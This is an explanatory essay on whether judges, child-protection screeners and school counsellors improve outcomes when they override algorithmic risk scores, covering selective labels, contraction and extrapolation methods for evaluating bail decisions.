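# Human Overrides of Algorithmic Risk Scores: Whether They Improve Outcomes in Courts, Child Protection and Schools

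## Risk scores, overrides and the argument for a human reviewer

Courts, child protection agencies and schools use statistical tools to estimate, from recorded data, how likely it is that a defendant will miss a court date, a child will come to harm at home, or a student will leave school without graduating. This estimate is called a risk score. In nearly every case, an official sees the score, makes the decision, and may go against the score. Supporters of this arrangement expect the official to catch the tool's mistakes. Studies can test whether officials do catch them and whether the people concerned end up better off.

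In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most of the court tools now in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Many of the tools are short lists of facts, each worth a fixed number of points.

### From a score to a decision

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States and reproduces one of the reports its bail judges read. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and being on probation or parole, then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest before the case ends. Researchers call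 either event misconduct. The defendant in the sample report scored 5 for failure to appear and 4 for new arrest, and the report recommended release on condition of reporting to a pretrial officer in person. A new-arrest score of 6 would have led to a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score was.

Officials set the threshold between scores of 5 and 6. Data can show how often people with a given score are arrested again, but cannot determine how much risk justifies jail. Officials must decide whether a 20, 35 or 45 per cent chance of reoffending counts as high, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a choice of values, since a lower threshold flags more of the people who would reoffend and also more of those who would not.

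Places that use similar scores differ widely in what counts as an override. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used American bail tool supported by the organisation Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that the tool turns nine factors into two scores of 1 to 6 and a separate flag for violence. Each court system writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) specifies that the table should never include detention, so no score leads to a recommendation of jail. A judge who jails a defendant with the worst possible scores is therefore departing from the table, while a judge in the mid-Atlantic city who does the same is following the tool.

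A recommendation is the action that officials have attached to a score by setting a threshold. An override is a human decision that differs from the recommendation, or from the action that the score plainly implies. It is harsh if it means more intervention and lenient if it means less. Jailing the defendant in the sample report would be a harsh override, and freeing someone with a new-arrest score of 6 would be a lenient one. The sample defendant was a likely candidate for a harsh override. According to the report, the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children, facts that the algorithm did not use. A pretrial officer had also urged the judge to override the recommendation, noting a threat to a victim, witness or the community, signs of mental illness that might prove harmful, and a current release on similar charges.

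Child protection hotlines decide whether to send a report of maltreatment for investigation (screen it in) or close it without one (screen it out). Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score for this decision since 2016. *Frequently-Asked Questions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) describes how the early versions worked. A call screener enters the details of the call, and the tool draws on more than 100 factors from county records to score every child in the household from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score. If it is above a threshold, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in". The county set the threshold to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. A supervisor can still screen out a flagged report, which is a lenient override, and the county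 documents and reviews such cases.

The 2019 document describes the score as predicting placement away from home within two years of an investigation. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's current description, defines it as the likelihood of the child "experiencing harm within two years". A removal ordered by a judge is an imperfect stand-in for harm, so a supervisor who disagrees with the score may be judging something slightly different from what the model predicts.

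In schools the usual tool is an early warning system, software that flags students it predicts will fail, drop out or graduate late. For example, a ninth-grader might have missed fifteen days since September and failed algebra. The software estimates her chance of dropping out from her attendance, marks and disciplinary record. If the estimate passes a level chosen by the district, a red flag appears beside her name on a counsellor's screen. The flag often comes with no instruction, only the implication that somebody should talk to her. A counsellor who knows that she had glandular fever and has since caught up on the work might leave her alone, which would be a lenient override. These terms fit schools awkwardly, because a teacher who sends an unflagged student for extra tutoring has made a "harsh" override even though she means to help.

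### What counts as an override

Some risk tools give only a score, while others also recommend a decision. Kentucky added recommendations while its judges kept using the same scoring sheet, which is why the economist Alex Albright chose to study it. Until June 2011, the state's judges learned only whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. Then the legislature recommended that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an account of Albright's research, reports that scores ran from 0 to 24, with high risk starting at 14. A judge who required money bail from a defendant who scored 13 was therefore making a harsh override in July 2011, but not in May. For a defendant who scored 14, judges still had nothing to override, because the legislature had made no recommendation about high-risk cases. So when a tool gives only a score, anyone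 counting overrides must first decide what decision each score should lead to.

A second distinction, between policy and discretionary overrides, comes from federal probation in the United States. Probation officers score the people they supervise on 15 items, and the total, from 0 to 18 points, places each person in one of four levels of supervision. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to move someone to a different level. A policy override applies to people in categories named by judicial policy: people convicted of sex offences, people with persistently violent behaviour, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. A discretionary override applies when the officer believes the score is wrong for a particular person, and the officer must write a full justification. A supervisor must approve both kinds.

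Only discretionary overrides test an officer's judgement. An officer shows no special insight into a man by raising his supervision level because policy names his offence. The conviction is on file, and the tool's designers could have given it points if it had helped them predict rearrest. If policy overrides turn out badly, the policy is at fault.

Even a discretionary override need not involve any disagreement about the facts. In Angelova and colleagues' model, the tool computes a score a(X) from the recorded facts X and recommends release when a(X) is at or below a threshold s. The judge forms her own estimate h from the same facts, the score, the recommendation and whatever else she knows, and releases the defendant when h is at or below her own threshold t. She may rank every defendant exactly as the tool does and still override it regularly because she tolerates less risk, which makes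 her t lower than s. Or she may use the same threshold as the tool but rank defendants differently. She claims to know something about the defendant that the score doesn't reflect only in this second case, and the argument for human review rests mainly on that claim.

### The broken leg

Psychologists were arguing over that claim long before any court bought risk-scoring software. In clinical prediction, as they called it, a trained person weighed a case as a whole, while in statistical prediction a fixed formula combined recorded facts. Gordon Allport, who sided with the clinicians, objected that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because he is an individual with his own history.

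Paul Meehl generally favoured formulas, but his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gave the best example in favour of human judgement. A sociologist's equation gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation. It omits broken legs because they are rare and the sociologist's sample happened to contain none.

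The broken-leg example does much to justify overrides. It shows that a sound formula can still be wrong about a particular person, and that better statistics will not entirely fix this, because some facts will always be too rare for the data to capture. Similar cases arise in court. Suppose a defendant scores 5 for failure to appear because he missed two hearings, and the judge learns that he was in another county's jail on both dates.

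But the example assumes that the fracture is certain, that it obviously bears on a trip to the cinema, and that it is strong enough evidence to overturn odds of nine to one. Most of what a reviewer learns about a person is weaker than that. Suppose a score puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 20 per cent, and the local threshold for detention is 50 per cent. The odds of missing court are one to four. To bring them up to even, the judge needs a fact that, among defendants with the same score, is at least four times as common in those who go on to miss court as in those who turn up. If homeless defendants have often missed hearings before, and the score already counts missed hearings, then it already reflects part of the risk associated with homelessness, and a judge who adds homelessness again counts that part twice.

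Meehl's broken-leg example supports letting a reviewer override a score because of a rare, well-established and decisive fact, but not because of a general impression. It also doesn't show that reviewers will use this power only for such facts, since a sullen manner or an alarming charge can feel just as decisive at the time.

### Four premises

Cohen and colleagues report the usual defence of overrides in probation: a thorough investigation turns up things about a person that a points system cannot capture, so officers who use them could make the tool's predictions more accurate. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions errors in the data and unusual cases as reasons for letting a person depart from the tool. It also gives a reason of another sort, that people may regard a human decision as morally better and more legitimate. Someone can hold that view even if human decisions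 turn out slightly worse, and no study of outcomes could refute it. Some laws require a human reviewer partly on such grounds. The claim that review improves outcomes is more exposed, and it needs four things to be true:

1. The reviewer knows something relevant that the score leaves out.
2. The reviewer can tell it from noise.
3. The reviewer acts on it instead of deferring to the score.
4. The changed decision changes what happens to the person.

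How much a reviewer knows beyond the score depends on how the job is organised. Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that its software misses some duplicate records, so a score can omit anything filed under a child's second identity number. A screener with the caller on the line and the family's file open might well notice what is missing. Call screeners there also complained that the tool could not allow for help a family was already receiving and benefiting from. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city have much less to go on, because almost everything they know about a defendant is in the written report that contains the score. They generally decide from that report before the hearing, which is held by video and usually lasts under five minutes.

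Researchers use the term private information for facts that a reviewer has and the algorithm lacks, whether or not they are useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate the useful facts from the useless ones. Judges may respond to signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, which the data do not record and which might help to predict reoffending. They may also respond to things that predict nothing about the defendant, such as demeanour or their own tiredness. Angelova and colleagues add that the local football team's result that week can sway a judge too. A useless cue does not feel useless to the judge who responds to it. A defendant's apparent remorse, for example, may be informative or may be feigned.

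A reviewer who knows better than the score can't improve a decision if they follow the score anyway. Over-reliance means following a score when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A score is wrong when it misstates the risk given everything one could reasonably find out, and a single outcome rarely shows that. If a defendant with a 10 per cent risk of missing court does miss it, that doesn't prove the score wrong, because one in ten such defendants should be expected to miss court.

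Decision-makers can over-rely on a risk score without fully trusting it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a recommendation as a default that people are reluctant to depart from, so a judge may doubt a high-risk assessment and still hesitate to overrule it. Fear of blame can also make judges more severe. McKay points out that everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Urging staff to trust their own judgement more reduces over-reliance, but it also increases under-reliance unless they can tell good scores from bad ones.

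The last premise is easy to overlook because a decision can be mistaken for its result. McKay describes a Kentucky defendant whose judge set bail at $7,500. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail, while a richer man under the same order would have gone home. In Allegheny County, a supervisor who screens in a report starts an investigation, but the investigators do not see the score and reach their own conclusions, so the case may close with nothing changed for the child. A teacher who spots a struggling student whom the software missed can do little for that student if the school has no tutor to offer.

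Because all four conditions must hold in the same case, the benefits of review can shrink quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers know a telling fact in 10% of cases, recognise it half the time, and act on it in 80% of the cases where they recognise it, and that the new decision makes a difference in half of the cases where they act. Review then helps 2 people in every 100. That benefit must be weighed against the harm to people whose decisions got worse because a reviewer mistook an uninformative detail for a telling fact.

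No single body of research covers the whole chain. Studies of bail judges compare the misconduct of the defendants they release with what would have happened if the score alone had decided, so they mainly test whether judges have useful knowledge and can separate it from noise. Studies of probation overrides test much the same thing by checking whether the adjusted risk levels predict rearrest better than the original ones. Research on hotlines has focused more on whether screeners notice a wrong score and resist it, and randomised trials in child protection test whether giving staff a score changes what happens to children. The evidence from schools mostly concerns the final step, what a school does for a student who has been flagged. So proof that some judges read bail reports well would not show that a phone call home keeps a flagged ninth-grader in school.

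## What it means for an override to improve an outcome

An override improves an outcome only in comparison with another way of deciding the same case. Officials can decide without a score, as they did before the software was introduced. They can see the score and depart from it when they see fit, which is the usual arrangement. Or the agency can follow every recommendation automatically. Comparing officials who have the score with officials who lack it shows whether the score helps, while comparing officials who have the score with automatic decisions shows whether their overrides help.

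Giving a judge a risk score can improve her decisions even when her overrides make outcomes worse than following the score would. Suppose a judge working without a score releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 11 of the 60 commit misconduct. Given the score, she again releases 60, and 8 commit misconduct. If the court had released the 60 defendants with the lowest scores, 6 would have committed misconduct. Her overrides therefore led to two more defendants committing misconduct than following the score would have. A court that looked only at the fall from 11 to 8 might credit her discretion for it.

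Research on people working with AI often finds this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a statistical summary of many experiments, uses "augmentation" for a combination that beats the person alone and "synergy" (also called complementarity) for one that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. A follow-up by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), pooled 1,955 results and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI working alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any one court or hotline.

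Overrides can also improve outcomes without meeting the stricter test of synergy. If a tool is worse than the judge, her overrides may improve on the score alone, even though the court would do better still without the tool.

### What a trial can compare

Most trials in this field randomise access to the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a trial randomly selected the cases in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment before choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant without a deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used this trial to work out which comparisons such a design supports.

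The researchers count two kinds of mistake: a signature bond followed by misconduct, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind can't be observed, because nobody knows what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But because cases are randomly assigned to have the score available or not, the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge gives signature bonds to 5 more of these defendants per 100 when the score is available, the judge must be demanding cash needlessly from 5 fewer. The researchers can therefore calculate the change in needless cash bail without knowing the total in either group.

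The Dane County trial shows whether the score helps but not whether overrides do, because it had no group of defendants whose cases were decided by the score alone. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, the result of following the tool is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results, by assuming the worst and then the best about those defendants. Even that range counted against the tool, which was harsher than the judge.

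It would often be unlawful to decide a comparison group's cases by score alone. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a trial in which child protection teams could consult a score for a randomly chosen set of families. The law sets its own grounds for an investigation, and these do not always match a high score, so the trial could not base decisions on the score alone. Instead, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They chose 30 per cent because the teams investigated about that share.

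### Skill and preference

It matters that judges and the algorithm are compared at the same release rate, because some overrides reflect only a different tolerance for risk. A judge's predictions can be more or less accurate than the algorithm's only when she ranks defendants differently.

Suppose that 20 of the same 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. The algorithm recommends releasing 60. Judge Ames is the judge whose released defendants committed 8 cases of misconduct, and a colleague, Judge Birch, sees the same defendants. The table gives the number of released defendants who commit misconduct, with the rate in brackets.

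| Defendants released | Algorithm | Judge Ames | Judge Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 (5%) | 3 (7.5%) | – |
| 60 | 6 (10%) | 8 (13.3%) | 5 (8.3%) |
| 80 | 12 (15%) | – | 10 (12.5%) |

When everyone releases 60 defendants, Birch does better than the algorithm and Ames does worse. Now suppose that Ames releases only 40 and Birch releases 80, but neither changes how she ranks the defendants. Ames's misconduct rate is now 7.5 per cent and Birch's is 12.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under the official recommendation. Ames now looks better than the recommendation and Birch looks worse, because their release rates changed.

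Angelova and colleagues avoid this error by moving the algorithm's threshold until it releases the same share of defendants as the judge. Their measure is

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judge $j$ releases, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate the algorithm would have produced at her release rate. A positive number means that her discretion made decisions less accurate. Ames, releasing 40, scores 7.5 − 5 = +2.5 percentage points. Birch, releasing 80, scores 12.5 − 15 = −2.5. A third judge who simply released the 40 defendants with the lowest scores would override the recommendation 20 times and score exactly zero. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' release rates ran from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent, so measuring them all against one fixed recommendation would have confused leniency with skill.

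Another advantage of an equal release rate is that the verdict doesn't depend on how much one minds each kind of mistake. Birch and the algorithm each release 80 people and jail 20, but Birch makes two fewer mistakes of each kind. Two fewer of the people she releases commit misconduct, which means two more of the people she jails would have committed it, so she jails two fewer people needlessly.

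When two decision-makers release people at different rates, comparing their results requires someone to weigh needless detentions against misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues count each release that ends in misconduct as 1 and each needless detention as $\ell$, then add them up. The official recommendation leads to 6 cases of misconduct and 26 needless detentions, a total of $6 + 26\ell$. Birch, who releases 80 people, has a total of $10 + 10\ell$. Her decisions are better if $\ell$ is above one quarter, that is, if jailing four people needlessly is worse than one case of misconduct. Court records do not contain the value of $\ell$. A judge who releases too few people may well be doing harm, but nobody can establish that from her misconduct rate.

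### Risk and benefit

So far the example has assumed that acting on a high risk does some good. Jail does stop most people from missing court, but many other interventions are less certain to work. A student with a 90 per cent chance of dropping out may have problems that tutoring does little to solve, so it lowers her chance only to 88 per cent. The same tutoring might lower a classmate's chance from 50 per cent to 30. The classmate would then benefit ten times as much, despite being at lower risk.

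Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured a gap of this kind at the City University of New York. In a 2017 trial, randomly chosen community college students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications, which raised filing by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent. The economists then estimated the effect of reminding only half the students. Reminding the half least likely to file would have raised filing from 36.5 to about 38.5 per cent, a smaller increase than reminding a random half. Reminding the half with the largest estimated response would have raised it to 41.2 per cent. The likely reason is that a text message is a weak prompt and works best on students who were already close to filing.

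Stronger help may work differently. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of grants to poor families in India, job training, small classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, the people at highest risk gained more on average, but gains varied widely among people with the same risk. Choosing people by expected gain worked much better when the researchers could estimate gains accurately, which they simulated by giving their model part of the outcome data in advance. In most of the trials, the information available beforehand was not enough to estimate gains accurately.

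An adviser may therefore have good reason to pass over the student with the highest score, even if she has no software to confirm it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, treats choosing whom to help as a different kind of expertise from predicting who will fail. An evaluation of her work should compare how students fared under her choices with how they would have fared if she had followed the scores, rather than count how many of the students she chose were truly at risk. Grimon and Mills suspect that something similar happened in their child protection trial, where children fared better even though teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

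Bail decisions raise the same problem when the choice is between cash bail and a signature bond. In a fuller version of their paper from 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues concede that the right decision may depend on what a defendant would do under each option, but their method uses only what he would do on a signature bond. Some defendants would commit misconduct under either option. The analysis counts requiring cash bail from them as correct, even though it would not prevent the misconduct.

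### Proxy targets

A tool can only learn to predict recorded events, which are often stand-ins, or proxies, for the events officials care about. Courts, for example, care about crime, but their data record arrests. Suppose two defendants are equally likely to sell drugs while awaiting trial, but police patrol one man's street far more heavily. He is more likely to be arrested, so a tool that predicts arrests accurately will give him the higher score. A judge who treats the two men alike will look less accurate when her decisions are checked against arrests, even though she judged their risk of committing a crime correctly.

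This possibility weakens any assessment of overrides based on arrests, but it doesn't mean that every override that looks bad by that measure was sound. Missed court dates depend much less than arrests on where police patrol, and Angelova and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the city's judges when they counted only missed court dates.

Child protection tools often predict removal to foster care. Grimon and Mills explain that designers choose this outcome because it is one of the stronger signs of serious concern in an agency's own files. But the agency's decisions affect whether a child is removed. Removal usually follows an investigation, so a team that investigates a low-scoring family makes removal more likely, and a removal would then make the decision to investigate look correct. Grimon and Mills instead judged the decisions by hospital records, looking for injuries and other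 conditions associated with maltreatment.

In schools, the proxy may be late graduation, but a counsellor wants to know who needs help. If the score flags a student who takes an extra year because she works evenings, the prediction will count as correct even if she is coping well. Another student may pass every course and be desperately unhappy. A counsellor who sees him instead of her will make the statistics worse, but may be right to do so.

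### Aims other than accuracy

An official sometimes has a reason to depart from a score even when the prediction is sound and its target is the right one. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city have little room to do this, because the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, however, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, neither of which is a forecast about the defendant. A defendant's youth, for example, can raise the risk score and also give the judge a reason for leniency.

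Suppose a judge spares ten teenagers with high scores from prison and imprisons ten older defendants with lower scores, and this leads to two extra offences. Her overrides reduced predictive accuracy, but they can still be right if the law allows leniency to the young, the teenagers benefit, and that benefit is worth two offences. Equal treatment of racial or other groups can also justify a loss of accuracy. Grimon and Mills estimate that their score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did unaided. They found no sign that those children would have been safer than under the teams who used the score with discretion.

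If an override can be judged against many aims, people can choose the aim after seeing the result, and no result could show that the override was a mistake. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant can call it mercy if he reoffends and good judgement if he doesn't. If she jails a low-risk defendant, she can say that the charge was serious.

The remedy is to declare the aims before the results come in and then measure each one. Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges who did worse than the algorithm might have cared more about other aims, such as preventing violent crime or treating white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct risk alike. Those judges still did worse when only violent offences were counted. Racial fairness did not explain their performance either, since the judges who predicted better also tended to produce smaller racial disparities.

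Officials can declare both an aim and how much weight it gets. Sharma and Wilder model a policymaker who cares most about the worst-off by giving extra weight to gains for people at higher risk. An agency might announce, for example, that a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk counts three times as much as the same gain for someone at the 25th. Anyone could then check whether its staff's overrides outperformed the score by that standard.

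Decision-makers can declare their aims in advance without foreseeing every fact. For example, a judge may learn that a defendant missed hearings because he was in jail. She is still trying to predict whether he will come to court, so she needs no new aim to justify releasing him. Researchers can test her judgement by checking whether he and others she releases for similar reasons come to court.

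## Selective labels: why the results of many overrides are never seen

A judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice will eventually learn whether the defendant comes to court, but a judge who jails a defendant against its advice can't learn whether he would have come. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is the recorded outcome researchers use to check a prediction, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have one.

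The difficulty also arises outside courts. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved an application that the software would have refused, but not when they refused one that it would have approved, because no loan was made.

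### The gap in the records

Let X stand for a defendant's recorded facts, D = 1 for release and D = 0 for detention. Let Y = 1 if he would commit misconduct when released. Y describes what he would do if he were free, so it has a value for a jailed defendant too, though nobody ever observes it. Among people with the same recorded facts, the misconduct rate if everyone went free is

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X) = P(Y{=}1 \mid X, D{=}1)\,P(D{=}1 \mid X) + P(Y{=}1 \mid X, D{=}0)\,P(D{=}0 \mid X)$$

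Court files supply the release and detention rates and the misconduct rate among released people, P(Y=1 | X, D=1), but not the rate among jailed people, P(Y=1 | X, D=0). De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such files learns the risk among people a human has already selected, which may differ from the risk in general.

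In a typical database, a jailed defendant has no new arrest or missed hearing, just like a released defendant who was not rearrested and attended every hearing. A careless analyst can therefore overlook the missing outcomes and average the two groups together, which means counting every detention as a success for public safety and assuming that every jailed defendant would have been harmless if released.

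Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants. Judges follow it for 880 of them and jail the other 120. Of the 880 released, 132 (15 per cent) commit misconduct. If the court had followed every recommendation, between 132 and 252 of the 1,000 would have committed misconduct, or 13.2 to 25.2 per cent, depending on how many of the 120 jailed defendants would have done so.

| Number of the 120 who would have committed misconduct | Rate if all 1,000 went free | Verdict on the 120 harsh overrides |
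|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | All needless |
| 18 | 15.0% | No better than jailing 120 people at random |
| 48 | 18.0% | Better than chance, but 72 needless |
| 120 | 25.2% | All correct |

The court's files fit all four rows equally well.

Officials know much more about overrides that release people. Suppose the tool recommends jail for another 200 defendants and judges free 108 of them, of whom 32 commit misconduct. (Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool about this often. Angelova and colleagues found that they jailed 12 per cent of the people it would have released and freed 54 per cent of those it would have jailed.) The court can look up each of the 32 failures, but it can't tell which of the 120 defendants jailed by override were detained needlessly. If it learns only from its known mistakes, which all involve people it released, it will probably grow harsher.

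Even the lenient overrides can be only partly evaluated. The court knows that 30 per cent of the 108 people the judges released committed misconduct, but whether the judges picked the right 108 depends on how many of the 92 they left in jail would have done so if released, which is unknown. If 60 would have, the judges chose well, but if only 20 would have, they freed the riskier group.

Researchers who ignore the gap can make judges look worse or better than they are. They might take the 15 per cent misconduct rate among the 880 released defendants as the rate the score alone would have produced. If the 120 jailed defendants were riskier, and 48 of them would have committed misconduct, the true rate is 18 per cent. The score then looks three percentage points better than it is, and the judges look worse by comparison. If the 120 were safer than the rest, the error favours the judges.

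### Assuming that similar people behave alike

A common remedy for missing outcomes is to estimate them from people with the same recorded facts whose outcomes are known. If judges release half the defendants with a certain record, a researcher can count each released defendant twice, once for himself and once for a jailed defendant. This gives the right answer if the jailed and released defendants with that record are equally risky on average, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that, under this assumption, researchers can work out exactly which trade-offs between accuracy and fairness an algorithm can achieve. Without it, they can generally obtain only a range.

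Assuming that jailed and released people with the same record are equally risky nearly settles in advance whether overrides help. If judges know things that the score omits and use them well, the people they jail will be riskier than the people they release with the same record. Assuming equal risk therefore amounts to assuming that the judges' private information is useless.

Counting people twice also fails when no one with a given charge is released before trial, because the researcher has no released counterpart to count. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova give the example of New Hampshire, where a person arrested for murder, or for violating a domestic violence protective order, may be ineligible for pretrial release.

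They propose filling these gaps with the officials' own judgments. Where a model predicts that officials would almost never make the decision that reveals the outcome (a chance below 5 per cent in their experiments), the researchers treat the officials' shared belief about the case as the outcome. In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) warn that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot show why they agree. The method may still help to build a better tool, but it is little use for testing overrides because it counts officials as correct wherever they agree.

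Asking other experts is less circular. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can leave the outcome unknown. The researchers check predictions against real outcomes when these are known, and use experts' guesses about what would otherwise have happened for the remaining cases. A court could ask retired judges to make similar guesses for a sample of its 120 harsh overrides, but these might contain the same errors as the original decisions.

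### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

One judge might jail a defendant whom another would release. Where courts assign cases roughly at random, each judge sees a similar mix of people, so a lenient judge's caseload includes outcomes for defendants like those a strict judge jails. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in a method they called contraction.

Suppose Judge Cole and Judge Dunn each see 100 comparable defendants. Cole releases 90, of whom 18 commit misconduct. Dunn releases 70, of whom 11 commit misconduct. A researcher takes Cole's 90 and counts the 20 with the highest algorithmic risk scores as jailed. If 9 of those 20 committed misconduct, then 9 cases remain among the other 70. Selecting by score would match Dunn's release rate with two fewer cases of misconduct. The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because Cole released all 90 defendants and their outcomes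 are on file.

For the same reason, contraction cannot show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does. The result is also imprecise if that judge has heard few cases.

A subtler weakness is that the algorithm benefits from some of Cole's knowledge, because she had already jailed ten people before it chose anyone. Suppose that five of the ten had low scores. A court following the score alone would have released those five and jailed five more of the people Cole released. If one of these additional five had committed misconduct after Cole released them, there would be 8 known cases among the 65 people still released, plus 0 to 5 among the low-scoring people Cole jailed. The court's total could be anywhere from 8 to 13, compared with Dunn's 11. For this reason, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan,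 Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes contraction as picking a single point from the range of answers that the data allow.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to bail in New York City. Its simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. The judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study does not directly test the effect of overriding them.

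Besides contraction, those headline figures depend on a simulation that reordered every defendant, including the ones judges had jailed, and filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed someone because of a fact that the records omit, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom. The released defendants with similar records would then be safer than he was, and the simulated gains would be too large. The algorithm also did better than the stricter judges under contraction, which doesn't require filling in missing outcomes, so the gain is unlikely to come entirely from this error.

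### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released every defendant with a score at or below some threshold, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the rate that the score alone would produce at that threshold. Angelova and colleagues estimate this rate by studying real judges who come close to releasing all such defendants.

They first set aside everyone whose score is above the threshold. For each judge, they then plot the misconduct rate among the remaining defendants she releases against the share she releases. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent see a misconduct rate of 13 per cent, and judges who release 90 per cent see 14 per cent. A straight line through these points reaches 15 per cent at full release. The economists repeat this at different thresholds to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if the score alone decided releases, at every release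 rate found among the city's judges.

The method depends on judges having comparable defendants. The city's 62 judges worked in rotating shifts, so Angelova and colleagues adjusted for the time and shift of each case, and confirmed that defendants' recorded characteristics were then similar across judges. The method also depends on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient judge. With all 37,855 cases included, a straight line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent at full release, while a more flexible line gave 13.5 per cent. These estimates are close because several judges released more than 90 per cent of defendants. In a court whose most lenient judge released 60 per cent, the line would have to extend 40 percentage points beyond the data, so its shape would matter far more.

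Differences in judges' skill can also tilt the line. Many studies that compare judges assume that a strict judge jails everyone a lenient judge would jail, and some others. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of two judges who break this rule when deciding whether people were negligent. One finds 95 per cent of negligent people and 5 per cent of careful people liable. The other finds 55 per cent of negligent people and 45 per cent of careful people liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall, but far fewer careful ones. A researcher who overlooks such a pattern may misjudge how being found liable affects people.

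Angelova and colleagues do not rely on that rule, which in their setting would mean that all judges predict equally well. They do need the average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates to continue up to a release rate of 100 per cent, and it may not if the lenient judges are also the more skilled ones. Suppose that 15 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. A strict judge with no skill releases 80 of them and sees a misconduct rate of 15 per cent, while a lenient and skilled judge releases 95 and sees 13.5 per cent. A line through those two points reaches 13 per cent at full release, two points below the true rate, so the score looks better than it is. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who beat the algorithm were spread evenly across release rates, which is reassuring, although Angelova and colleagues used the same extrapolation to identify those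 judges.

### Working with a range

Researchers can calculate a best and a worst case without assuming anything about jailed defendants, as in the example of 1,000 defendants. When Angelova and colleagues did this, they found that anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of judges could have done worse than the algorithm. The range is so wide because the judges jailed 17 per cent of defendants, while the gaps in accuracy they hoped to measure were only a few percentage points.

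Combining this approach with extrapolation narrows the range greatly. In one analysis, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each threshold, then assumed the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone beyond that point. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90 per cent in the main analysis. The result changes little because, at the lower thresholds, at least one judge usually released everyone.

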